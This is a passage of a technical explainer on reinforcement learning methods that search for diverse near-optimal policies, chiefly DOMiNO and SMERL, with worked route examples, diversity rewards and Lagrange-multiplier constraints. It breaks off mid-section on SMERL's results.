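# Searching for diverse reinforcement learning policies under near-optimality constraints

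## What does it mean to search for different policies that are all nearly optimal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training normally produces a single policy, or way of acting, but many tasks have several good ones. A legged robot can cross a room with different gaits, and a van can reach the same address by different roads. Some researchers look for a set of policies that must each perform nearly as well as the best one, and most of this work has been published since 2019. One reason to do this is that an alternative policy may still work after the usual one has failed. A human expert can also choose among the policies using criteria that the reward leaves out.

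### Policies, returns and occupancy

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, averaged over many runs. In tasks with no natural end, researchers either use the average reward per step or discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

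The extrinsic reward defines the task. Many of the methods add a diversity reward, which a policy receives for behaving differently from the other policies in the set.

Two policies with the same return may behave alike or quite differently, so measuring difference takes a fuller description of each policy. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use the occupancy measure d(s, a), the proportion of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. These proportions fix the policy in every state that it visits, because dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the probability of choosing a there. They also yield the return, as a plain weighted sum over all states and actions:

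average reward per step = Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a)

This sum reduces a table with perhaps millions of entries to one number, so many different tables can produce the same or nearly the same number.

Comparing whole tables is impractical for a robot whose joints move continuously. DOMiNO compares expected features instead. The researcher picks some measurements φ(s, a), such as the positions and velocities of the joints, and averages them over the occupancy measure:

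ψ = Σ φ(s, a) · d(s, a)

The discounted version is called successor features. Each policy is represented by a short vector, and the difference between two policies is the ordinary distance between their vectors. The choice of measurements matters because two policies with equal averages count as identical even if their movements differ.

Most algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and they can stall at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although some quite different policy earns more. In most other uses of neural networks, researchers care little which local optimum they reach, since they expect nearly all of them to perform about as well as the best. In reinforcement learning, however, different local optima can be substantially different strategies, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy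 Optimization*, the paper that introduced RSPO. Some of those strategies may also be poor. RSPO looks for policies that are locally optimal, which is a separate condition from being nearly optimal.

### Why one reward admits several good behaviours

*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes tasks where several policies achieve the same best return, such as a maze with two equally short paths, from tasks where a small loss of reward makes no practical difference. In the second kind, any policy within that margin is acceptable.

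Problems with several exactly optimal policies are easy to construct. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a problem with three actions, where two give a reward of 1 and the third gives 0. Every policy that avoids the third action is optimal, however it divides its choices between the other two. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DvD, gives a decision process with four states and three actions in each, where five distinct policies all achieve the maximum reward.

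Slack is probably more useful in practice than exact ties, because a slight change to the rewards breaks a tie. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a forest that several paths cross. A conventional algorithm may learn only the shortest path and fail when something blocks it. A person who has walked the forest also remembers the longer paths and takes one of them instead. Their method, SMERL, stores multiple policies in a latent-conditioned policy, which is a single network that takes an extra input z and behaves as a different policy for each value of z.

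There is more room for different near-optimal policies when the reward is simple and the body or environment is complicated. For example, one task in the DOMiNO experiments rewards a simulated two-legged walker for standing, and the walker can get a high reward by standing on both legs or balancing on either one.

### The near-optimal set

Write R(π) for the return of a policy and R⋆ for the best return that any policy can achieve. The literature states near-optimality in two forms:

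- as a ratio, R(π) ≥ α · R⋆
- as a gap, R(π) ≥ R⋆ − ε

The optimality ratio α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, every policy in the set must reach at least nine tenths of the best return, R⋆. The optimality gap ε is the amount of return a policy may lose relative to R⋆. SMERL uses the gap, and DOMiNO uses the ratio. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue et al., 2021) proposed DOMiNO's precursor, Diverse Successive Policies, which also uses the ratio. In a realistic task R⋆ is not known beforehand, so all three methods estimate it from a policy trained on the extrinsic reward alone.

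Suppose a delivery robot has four routes to a depot. We describe each route by two features, its average distance east and its average distance north of the direct line.

| Route | Return | Features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (0, 0) |
| B | 9.5 | (1, 0) |
| C | 8 | (0, 2) |
| D | 2 | (5, 5) |

The best return is 10. Three settings of α give different near-optimal sets, and each set has a different pair of routes that are farthest apart.

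| α | Lowest return allowed | Same margin as ε | Routes that qualify | Farthest pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | A, B | A and B | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | A, B, C | B and C | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | A, B, C, D | A and D | √50 ≈ 7.07 |

At α = 0.8, the most different pair leaves out A, the best route. At α = 0.2, the distance between the most different pair more than triples, but only because D is now allowed, and D earns a fifth of what A earns. Lowering α can only add routes, so it never reduces the greatest available distance. In the 2021 paper, Zahavy and colleagues make the same observation about policies in general. They add that if rewards are never negative, setting α = 0 removes the constraint, and the search is then for diversity alone.

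The ratio and the gap agree in the table because each ε was chosen to match its α, but they can disagree when the returns are shifted or rescaled. Adding 10 to every return keeps the differences between routes the same and raises the best return to 20. A ratio of 0.9 then allows returns down to 18, so C, at exactly 18, now qualifies, while a gap of 1 still admits only A and B. Multiplying every original return by 10 instead doesn't change which routes the ratio admits, but a gap of 1 now excludes B. The ratio also fails when returns are negative. If the best return is −10, a ratio of 0.9 requires at least −9, which no policy can reach. A value of α or ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the task's reward is defined.

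### Three ways to pose the search

Defining the set does not settle how to search it. Three formulations are in use, and they treat reward and difference in different ways.

The **reward floor** formulation maximises the difference among the policies while requiring every policy to satisfy R(π) ≥ α · R⋆ (or R⋆ − ε). DOMiNO and SMERL both start from this problem, as do more recent methods such as the one for robot manipulation in *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025). In the example with four routes, asking for two policies with α = 0.8 gives B and C.

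A **difference floor** formulation maximises the return of each policy while requiring it to differ from the others by at least δ, the novelty threshold. RSPO takes this approach and finds its policies one after another, comparing each new one with those already found. If the search starts from A, a threshold of 1 gives B next. At 1.5, B is too close to A, so the search finds C instead. At 3, only D is far enough away, and the search must accept it despite its return of 2, because this formulation sets no lower limit on return. Zhou and colleagues left that limit out because different Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) can have very different payoffs in games with several players, and a lower limit could rule out some of the strategies they wanted to find.

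A **weighted-sum** method maximises total return plus λ times the difference between policies, without constraining either. DvD is one such method. It measures difference by population diversity, the determinant of a matrix of similarities between policies, and adjusts λ during training.

Maximizing the weighted sum can give quite different answers from imposing a reward floor. If we score each pair of routes by the sum of their returns plus λ times the distance between them, the best pair at λ = 1.2 is A and B, two nearly identical routes, with a score of 20.7. At λ = 1.3 it is A and D, a good route and a bad one, with 21.2. No value of λ selects a pair that contains C, although C is a good route for anyone willing to give up a fifth of the return. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues explain that solving a problem with fixed weights does not, in general, solve the constrained problem.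 They borrow the name "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it does. DOMiNO therefore uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the extrinsic reward that rise while a policy is below the floor and fall while it is above.

The formulations are less distinct when implemented. SMERL's stated problem has a reward floor, but its algorithm adds the diversity reward at a fixed weight once a policy is good enough, so Braun and colleagues list it among the methods that combine rewards linearly. DGPO uses both floors in one training run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two constrained problems cannot, in theory, be solved at the same time, but they defend the combination as an approximation because the two phases of training did not overlap in their experiments.

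### Older versions of the idea

Operations researchers had posed the reward-floor problem decades earlier, in public-sector planning. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that mathematical models omit important parts of a planning problem, so the best plan may be one the model ranks as inferior. Brill therefore argued that planners should use models to generate alternatives for people to examine. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure and tried it on a regional land-use plan. They observed that many solutions score almost the same on the modelled goals but involve drastically different decisions.

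*Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) describes their procedure, "Hop, Skip, and Jump". The analyst finds an optimal solution, adds some slack to its cost, and makes the result an upper limit. The next run keeps cost within that limit and minimises the sum of the decision variables that appeared in earlier solutions. If the cheapest energy plan relies on gas, the next plan uses as little gas as the budget permits. The analyst repeats this until the solutions stop changing much. Energy modellers still work this way. *ORACLE* (2025) writes the limit as cost ≤ v⋆(1 + ε), where v⋆ is the lowest cost and ε is a fraction of it. In SMERL, ε is an absolute amount.

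Evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by random variation and selection, turned to diversity to solve a different problem. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) addresses deception, where rewarding progress towards a goal leads the search into a dead end. Its example is a maze whose blind alleys pass close to the exit. Novelty search drops the goal from selection and scores each candidate by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in a space of behaviours, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates. In the paper's experiments, it solved the mazes in fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The purpose was still to reach one goal, and the score ignores performance, so a new way of falling over earns as much credit as a new way of walking. DOMiNO's measure of difference,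 the distance to the nearest other policy, is closely related to this score.

MAP-Elites, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), made performance a criterion again. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, alters it, and measures the features and performance of the result. The new solution enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant. The result is a map of the best solution found for each combination of features, even where that solution performs badly. Route D would keep its cell until the algorithm found a better route in the same cell, whereas a near-optimal set with α = 0.9 would exclude it.

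NOAH is the closest evolutionary counterpart to DOMiNO. Ulrich and Thiele (2011), in *Maximizing Population Diversity in Single-Objective Optimization*, give the example of an engineer who wants to see structurally different designs for a car's electronics, all within a fixed cost cap. NOAH searches for the most diverse population of a given size whose members all meet such a cap. It approaches the cap in stages, each time optimising cost for some generations, tightening the bound so that a set number of solutions still satisfy it, and then making the population as diverse as the bound allows.

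The planners' argument had reached reinforcement learning by 2019, when Masood and Doshi-Velez proposed in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* to find a collection of near-optimal policies so that a domain expert could explore the reasonable options. Their tests included a healthcare task. NOAH's staged procedure is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because each new bound would require solving a new set of reinforcement learning problems. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer Lagrange multipliers, which let all the policies train together under a single lower bound on value.

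## How does DOMiNO maximise difference above a reward floor?

DOMiNO (Zahavy et al.) searches for the most diverse set of n policies in which every policy meets the reward floor, R(π) ≥ α · R⋆.

DOMiNO converts the diversity objective into a reward for each state and action, and the reward floor into a weight on the extrinsic reward, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policies. Standard algorithms need this conversion because they maximise a reward given at each step, and a single step does not show how different a policy is from the others.

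### Turning distance into a reward

To score a set, DOMiNO takes each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour in expected features, squares it, adds up the squares and halves the total:

Diversity = ½ Σᵢ min ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² (the minimum is over all j ≠ i)

If two policies are nearly identical, both add almost nothing to this score, however far they are from the rest. An average over all pairs would hide the duplication. The paper calls the nearest-neighbour distance a Hausdorff distance, but mathematicians normally use that name for a different quantity.

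In the delivery example, routes A, B and C have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance 1, and C's nearest neighbour is A, at distance 2. The set's score is therefore ½ (1² + 1² + 2²) = 3.

The conversion to a reward relies on the return being a weighted sum, Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a). If a policy spends slightly more of its time taking action a in state s, its return changes in proportion to r(s, a). To make a policy increase some other quantity, we can therefore set the reward for each state and action to the rate at which that quantity changes with d(s, a). These rates together are the gradient of the quantity. With two policies, the quantity is ½ ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖². Extra time in (s, a) moves ψ₁ in the direction of φ(s, a), because ψ₁ is the sum of φ(s, a) · d₁(s, a), and half the squared distance then changes at the rate φ(s, a) · (ψ₁ − ψ₂). With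 more than two policies, DOMiNO uses the nearest neighbour, written j⋆:

diversity reward for policy i = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆)

The vector ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆ points away from the nearest neighbour, so the reward is higher in states whose measurements lie further in that direction. For route C the vector is (0, 2), so the reward is twice the robot's distance north, and a moment spent 3 units north earns 6. For B the vector is (1, 0), so B earns reward for distance east and none for distance north.

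Abbeel and Ng derived this reward with the opposite sign in 2004 for apprenticeship learning, where an agent has demonstrations from an expert but no reward function, and tries to match the expert's expected features as closely as possible. Their agent earns φ(s, a) · (ψ_expert − ψ). DOMiNO replaces the expert with the nearest neighbour, and the policy moves away from it.

The repulsion strengthens as policies separate. If C's average shifts to (0, 2.5), each unit north earns 2.5 instead of 2. Nothing in this reward stops C from moving further away, so the reward floor has to limit the separation. Identical policies have ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆ = 0, so this reward is zero in every state. DOMiNO starts training with the same feature averages for all its policies, so they must first separate through chance differences in their early behaviour.

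With three or more policies, the reward also leaves out part of the objective. Suppose policy 3's nearest neighbour is policy 2, while policy 2's nearest neighbour is policy 1. Moving policy 2 away from policy 3 could raise the total, but policy 2's reward only encourages distance from policy 1. Each policy follows the gradient of its own term in the sum, which is not quite the gradient of the full sum.

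Zahavy and colleagues present these steps as a general recipe: a researcher can define another diversity objective and use its gradient as the reward. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains a whole population directly, but starts from an objective that weights the interactions between policies by their quality.

### The Van der Waals reward

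Sometimes a researcher wants policies that differ by a certain amount and no more. DOMiNO's second objective borrows from the Van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short range and attract at longer range. Write ℓ for a policy's distance to its nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ for the target distance. Each policy then contributes

½ ℓ² − ⅕ ℓ⁵ / ℓ₀³

The first part is the repulsive objective from before. The second is the attraction, which is small at short distances and dominates at long ones because of its higher power. Differentiating with respect to ℓ gives ℓ − ℓ⁴/ℓ₀³, or ℓ · (1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³). The reward is therefore the old one multiplied by a factor:

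diversity reward for policy i = (1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³) · φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆)

The fractions ½ and ⅕ simplify this expression. The strength of the push is the factor times ℓ, because the vector ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆ has length ℓ.

| Distance ℓ | Factor | Push away from neighbour | Contribution to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ ℓ₀ | 0.875 | 0.4375 ℓ₀ | 0.119 ℓ₀² |
| ℓ₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 ℓ₀² |
| 2 ℓ₀ | −7 | −14 ℓ₀ | −4.4 ℓ₀² |

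At half the target distance, the policy receives seven eighths of the plain repulsive reward, and at the target it receives none. At twice the target distance, the inward pull is 32 times as strong as the outward push at half the target distance. With ℓ₀ = 1, route B is already at the target, while route C would lose 14 in reward for every unit it travels north.

At the target distance, only the extrinsic reward remains, so the policy can keep improving at the task. The plain repulsive reward keeps pushing policies apart at every distance. Zahavy and colleagues tried nine combinations of powers for the two forces and found little effect on the final return or diversity, although three combinations reached their final diversity more slowly.

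Other researchers have reused the objective. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) applies it with several constraints instead of one. *Dual-Force* (2025) estimates the forces offline, from data that another policy has already collected, and replaces the reward floor with constraints on imitating an expert.

### Keeping each policy above the floor

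The diversity reward alone would drive policies towards extreme behaviour, useful or not. Each policy except the first therefore has its own Lagrange multiplier μᵢ. In the theoretical version, policy i maximises its diversity reward plus μᵢ times the extrinsic reward. A multiplier that grew very large would inflate the reward and destabilise training, so DOMiNO passes it through the sigmoid function σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which always lies between 0 and 1:

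reward for policy i = σ(μᵢ) · extrinsic reward + (1 − σ(μᵢ)) · diversity reward

Training starts with σ(μᵢ) = 0.5, which gives the two rewards equal weight. From then on, DOMiNO adjusts μᵢ by gradient descent on

σ(μᵢ) · (R(πᵢ) − α · R(π₁))

Suppose the first policy earns 10 and α is 0.8, so the floor is 8. If policy i earns 7, the bracket is −1, so the descent step raises μᵢ to make the expression smaller, and the extrinsic reward counts for more. If policy i earns 9, the bracket is +1, μᵢ falls, and the diversity reward counts for more. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) describes the same mechanism, but with a multiplier that falls when a policy is below the floor.

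The first policy receives no diversity reward, and DOMiNO uses its current return, R(π₁), in place of R⋆. The floor is therefore low early in training and rises as the first policy improves. "Near-optimal" in DOMiNO's results means close to the first policy's return, so if that policy were stuck at a poor local optimum, the others could satisfy the constraint with poor returns. Zahavy and colleagues also tried setting the floor from the highest return of any policy in the set. This made little difference in their experiments, where the first policy was usually the best.

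Policies trained with the repulsive reward probably end up close to the floor. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the multipliers move towards the smallest weight on the extrinsic reward that still satisfies the constraint, because giving up any return above the floor could allow more diversity. With α = 0.9, the policies would then give up most of the permitted tenth of the return, even where losing the last part of it adds little diversity.

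### One network for all the policies

DOMiNO stores its policies in one latent-conditioned network. The network has a policy output, which gives action probabilities, and two value heads, which predict future reward. One head predicts extrinsic reward and the other diversity reward. Training repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a policy number z between 1 and n, with equal chances, and acts as that policy until the episode ends. It stores what happened together with z.
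2. The learner takes a batch of new and older episodes. For each step, it computes the diversity reward from the features of that step and the current feature averages of policy z and its nearest neighbour.
3. It works out, separately for each kind of reward, how much better or worse each action turned out than the value head had predicted. These differences are called advantages.
4. It combines the two advantages with the weights σ(μ_z) and 1 − σ(μ_z), and makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely.
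5. It updates the value heads, the multipliers, and the running averages of each policy's rewards and features.

A single value head that predicts the combined reward would, in principle, have the same effect on the policy. Zahavy and colleagues found two heads more stable because the two rewards can have very different scales. For the first policy, their code sets the diversity reward to zero and keeps its multiplier fixed.

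DOMiNO's running average of reward changes faster than its running average of features. In the main experiments, each update keeps 90% of the old reward average and 99% of the old feature average, so an old observation loses half its influence after about 7 updates for reward and about 69 for features. The multiplier therefore reacts quickly when a policy falls below the reward floor, while the direction of repulsion changes slowly. This gives the policy time to adapt to a diversity reward that keeps changing as its neighbours change.

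DOMiNO also has a discounted version that predicts successor features with an additional network head and doesn't need the running averages. The two versions performed about equally well at making a simulated walker stand.

### Why the convex guarantees do not carry over

DOMiNO takes its training scheme from work on convex Markov decision processes, where the goal is to find a policy that minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure instead of maximising the usual return. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) treats such a problem as a game between two players. One sets the rewards based on the average occupancy measure so far, and the other is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises them. If the first player uses the negative gradient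 of the function as the reward, and both players learn well enough, the average occupancy measure converges to an optimal solution. After K rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√K.

Apprenticeship learning meets the condition because the agent minimises squared distance to an expert, which is convex. DOMiNO does not meet it, because maximising squared distance is equivalent to minimising a concave function.

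Suppose, for example, that there is only one feature, policy 2 stays at ψ = 0, and policy 1 can reach any value between −1 and 2. If policy 1 is an apprentice trying to match policy 2, it moves to 0 from any starting point. If it maximises ½ψ² instead, the result depends on where it starts. Starting at 0.1, it reaches ψ = 2, which gives the best score, 2. Starting at −0.1, it follows the gradient to −1, where it scores only 0.5 and no small step can improve the score.

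Averaging also fails. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies the algorithm produced, and averaging helps when minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Here, the average of the two end points is 0.5, which scores 0.125, less than either end point. With three or more policies, the choice of nearest neighbour adds a complication, because the minimum of several convex functions is generally neither convex nor concave.

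Zahavy and colleagues briefly cover non-convex functions in their paper on convex problems. Their algorithm can still run on these functions, but it yields only upper and lower bounds on the best possible value, and the bounds are not guaranteed to meet. The DOMiNO paper acknowledges that its objectives fall outside the convex theory and defends their use empirically. It draws a comparison with deep learning, where methods designed for convex problems successfully train non-convex networks.

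That comparison is a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments. The gap in the theory also matters more for diversity than for the reward floor. After training, anyone can run a policy to check whether its return is above the floor, but it is harder to check whether a much more diverse set of policies would also have met it.

The same reversal of sign connects two older methods. GAIL trains an agent to imitate an expert, while DIAYN trains a set of skills without extrinsic reward, so that a classifier can identify which skill is running from the visited states. The paper on convex problems shows that both can use the same objective, the average divergence between each policy's occupancy measure and the mixture of them all. GAIL minimises this divergence and DIAYN maximises it, and only the minimisation is a convex problem.

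### The 2021 predecessor

Diverse Successive Policies, the method that Zahavy and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds policies one at a time. The first maximises the extrinsic reward. Each later one maximises a diversity reward, subject to the same α floor, while all the earlier policies stay as they are. The paper compares several diversity rewards and introduces two, both of which use the negative of the earlier policies' successor features:

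- average: −φ(s, a) · (mean of the earlier ψ)
- minimum: the smallest value of −φ(s, a) · ψₖ over the earlier policies k

The average reward fails when the features of earlier policies cancel out. If two earlier policies have features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their mean is (0, 0), and the reward is zero everywhere. With the minimum reward, states with a first feature of 0.5 or −0.5 both earn −0.5, so the new policy is penalised for resembling either earlier policy.

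Both rewards penalise correlation with earlier policies, and this correlation depends on where each feature has its zero. Route A in the delivery example has features (0, 0), so neither reward would push a second policy away from it. DOMiNO's reward instead depends on the difference ψᵢ − ψⱼ⋆, which stays the same if we move the origin.

The older rewards, however, are easier to optimise in theory. They contain only the successor features of finished policies, so they stay fixed while the new policy trains, and each round is an ordinary constrained problem with a linear objective. DOMiNO's reward contains ψᵢ, the features of the policy in training. In the 2021 paper, Zahavy and colleagues criticised DIAYN's reward for this kind of dependence. They proved that it leads to maximising a convex function, and warned that the search could stop at a set of policies less diverse than possible. DOMiNO's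 repulsive objective is open to the same criticism, but it lets all the policies adjust to one another, whereas a sequential method cannot revise an early choice that leaves little room for later ones.

The 2021 method already combined its rewards through a sigmoid, with an extra term that kept the weight away from 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at σ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at σ = 0.99, so a multiplier that reaches an extreme is slow to return. This can easily happen early in training, when a policy fails the constraint for many updates in a row. DOMiNO's published loss for the multipliers omits the extra term.

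In the experiments, the 2021 method found eight policies per task at α = 0.9, using a million environment steps for each. A simulated dog with no diversity reward learned to stand on four legs every time, but with the minimum reward it also learned several ways of standing on three. All but one of the policies for the walker's two tasks satisfied the constraint. Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity from videos without scoring it and ran each sequence of eight policies only once, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

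### Ten ways to stand

The main DOMiNO experiments use the same simulated bodies, from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the same features, the positions and velocities of the joints. On walker.stand, the standing task for the two-legged walker, Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies with the repulsive reward and α = 0.9. All ten earned high extrinsic reward, and between them they stood on both legs, balanced on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, spread the legs apart, and stamped.

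A person watching can tell these postures apart, which is better evidence of diversity than a large distance in feature space alone. The paper also measures these distances, varies α and ℓ₀, and tests the policies on altered bodies. It does not compare DOMiNO as a whole with earlier methods, and it describes the experiments as a way of gaining confidence in the approach.

The walker is also a favourable case, because joint positions describe a posture directly. If the agent saw only camera images, distances between average pixels might have little to do with behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues therefore tested whether DOMiNO could use features the network had learned. They used the output of the network's torso, the layers that all its heads share, as φ. They measured the diversity of the resulting policies in both feature spaces, averaging over 20 training runs.

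| Diversity measured in | Trained on joint observations | Trained on learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint observations | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Learned features | 2.14 ± 0.09 | 2.35 ± 0.09 |

The two rows have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. When diversity is measured in joint observations, policies trained on learned features are about 17% less diverse than those trained on joint observations. When it is measured in learned features, the policies trained on joint observations are about 9% less diverse. Most of the diversity carries over, and the paper calls the results comparable. However, this was an easy test, because the learned features were computed from joint positions and velocities, which already suited the task. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with images.

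Later work found DOMiNO harder to use on more demanding tasks. In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and on simulated robots whose task or physics changed between episodes. They argue that the version of DOMiNO that uses running averages is stable but needs a separate set of averages for every variation of the task. The version that predicts successor features avoids this, but the network must also learn those features while the policies are still changing, and prediction errors directly affect the diversity reward.

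Leon and colleagues also tried Lagrange multipliers and found them unsatisfactory in the racing simulator. DUPLEX keeps DOMiNO's repulsive reward but multiplies it by a sigmoid of the policy's margin over a return threshold. This factor is ½ at the threshold and approaches 1 above it and 0 below it. The diversity reward therefore shrinks as soon as performance drops, with no delay while a learned weight adjusts. In their experiments, only DUPLEX learned driving styles that were both different and competitive.

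*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on automated testing of the ice hockey game NHL 26, repeats the complaint about instability, citing Leon and colleagues. The two versions perform equally in the DOMiNO paper, but this does not contradict the complaint. In the Control Suite, a policy settles into a regular movement long before the episode ends, so simple averages and predicted features describe nearly the same behaviour, whereas driving a lap of a racing circuit never becomes that regular.

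## How does SMERL reward difference only when a policy is already good?

SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning) also looks for different policies above a reward floor, but it enforces the floor by adding a diversity reward only to episodes that collect enough extrinsic reward. Kumar and colleagues published it two years before DOMiNO.

They wanted an agent that trains in one environment and still copes when something in it changes. The ideal set of policies Π would have the best possible worst case:

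max over Π of [ min over test environments M′ of ( max over π in Π of R_M′(π) ) ]

In each test environment the agent uses whichever of its policies does best there, and the score of the set is the lowest of these returns. The agent can't optimise this directly because it never meets the test environments during training. The problem also has a trivial answer, as a reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues noted: if nothing limits the size of the set, it should contain every policy. SMERL therefore fixes the number of policies and solves a different problem:

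maximise I(τ; z) subject to R(π_z) ≥ R⋆ − ε for every z

Here π_z is the policy that the network follows for input z, and τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The mutual information I(τ; z) measures how much knowing the trajectory helps identify which policy produced it.

### Recognising a policy from the states it visits

For a single state s, mutual information is I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z|s), where H(z) is the uncertainty about z before seeing the state and H(z|s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With five equally likely policies, H(z) is log 5, or about 1.61. The mutual information is therefore about 1.61 if every state identifies the policy, and 0 if states provide no information about it.

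SMERL works with single states because there are too many possible trajectories to handle. Kumar and colleagues write that the sum of I(s_t; z) over all steps is a lower bound on I(τ; z). They cite *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), but the bound in that paper uses the average over steps. The sum is not a lower bound in general. If each of 100 states reveals which of five policies is running, the sum is 161, while I(τ; z) cannot exceed 1.61. This error is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, because the same policies maximise both the sum and the average.

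Single states carry less information than trajectories. Suppose one robot patrols the corners of a square clockwise and another anticlockwise. Their trajectories differ, but over a long patrol each robot spends a quarter of its time at every corner, so its direction can't be inferred from its position at an unknown moment.

The diversity reward itself comes from DIAYN, the skill-learning method that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced. Computing H(z|s) exactly would require the true probability of each policy given the state. DIAYN trains a neural network, the discriminator q(z|s), to estimate this probability. On average, no estimate can give the correct answer a higher log-probability than the true one does, so

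I(s; z) ≥ average of [ log q(z|s) − log p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing policy z. The expression in brackets is the diversity reward for visiting s. With five policies, p(z) is 0.2 and the reward takes values such as these:

| Probability that q gives to the correct policy | Diversity reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.02 | −2.30 |

The diversity reward has a ceiling, so once the discriminator is certain, moving the policies further apart doesn't increase it. DOMiNO's repulsive reward, by contrast, keeps growing with distance. The policies and the discriminator improve together. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) describes this as a cooperative game in which the trajectory is a message and the discriminator decodes it.

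SMERL keeps most of DIAYN's design. Both methods fix p(z) to be uniform. An earlier method learned p(z) and drew the more distinctive skills more often, so the others got little training. On a simulated running robot, it soon used only a handful of skills. DIAYN also distinguishes skills by the states they visit rather than by their actions, because an observer cannot see an action that doesn't affect the environment, such as a robot arm gripping a cup harder. Finally, it rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible, and a random policy stays recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other policies visit.

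Using DIAYN without extrinsic reward, the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. These behaviors are easy to tell apart, but only some would help it reach a goal.

### The switch and the baseline

SMERL adds the discriminator reward to the extrinsic reward only above the floor:

reward = extrinsic reward + α̃ · 1[R(π_z) ≥ R⋆ − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

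1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues write the weight as α; the tilde here distinguishes it from the optimality ratio. In the delivery example with ε = 2, routes A, B and C earn the diversity reward, but D earns none, however easy it is to recognise. Zahavy and colleagues also define a "reverse SMERL", which always gives the diversity reward and adds the extrinsic reward only below the floor.

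The diversity reward can be much larger than the extrinsic one. Kumar and colleagues set α̃ to 10 in most of their experiments, so the diversity reward can reach 16.1 per step with five policies. On HalfCheetah-Goal, where the runner has to reach a point 3 units away, the extrinsic reward is the negative of the remaining distance, so it starts at −3 and rises towards 0. A policy above the floor therefore has far more to gain from being recognisable than from getting closer to the goal. Its return stays up mainly because it would lose the diversity reward if it dropped below the floor.

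To set the floor, SMERL needs a value for R⋆ before it starts. Kumar and colleagues first train a baseline agent on the extrinsic reward alone, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also encourages random actions. They treat the return of this one run as the best achievable. A reviewer of their paper objected that SMERL requires another method to solve the task beforehand. DOMiNO gets its reference return from its first policy during training, with no extra run. In both methods, a poor reference policy would set the floor too low.

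They then set ε to a tenth of the baseline's return, or a twentieth in the point-mass task below. Negative returns are a problem here, as they are for the optimality ratio, because subtracting a tenth of a negative return puts the floor above the baseline. Presumably they used the absolute value of the return, since their definition requires ε to be positive.

The formula also refers to a policy's expected return, but the algorithm compares the floor with the total reward of a single episode. A weak policy can therefore earn the diversity reward in a lucky episode, and a good one can miss it. The returns that Kumar and colleagues report for the unaltered training environments, from one training run each, give a rough idea of how well the switch holds the floor:

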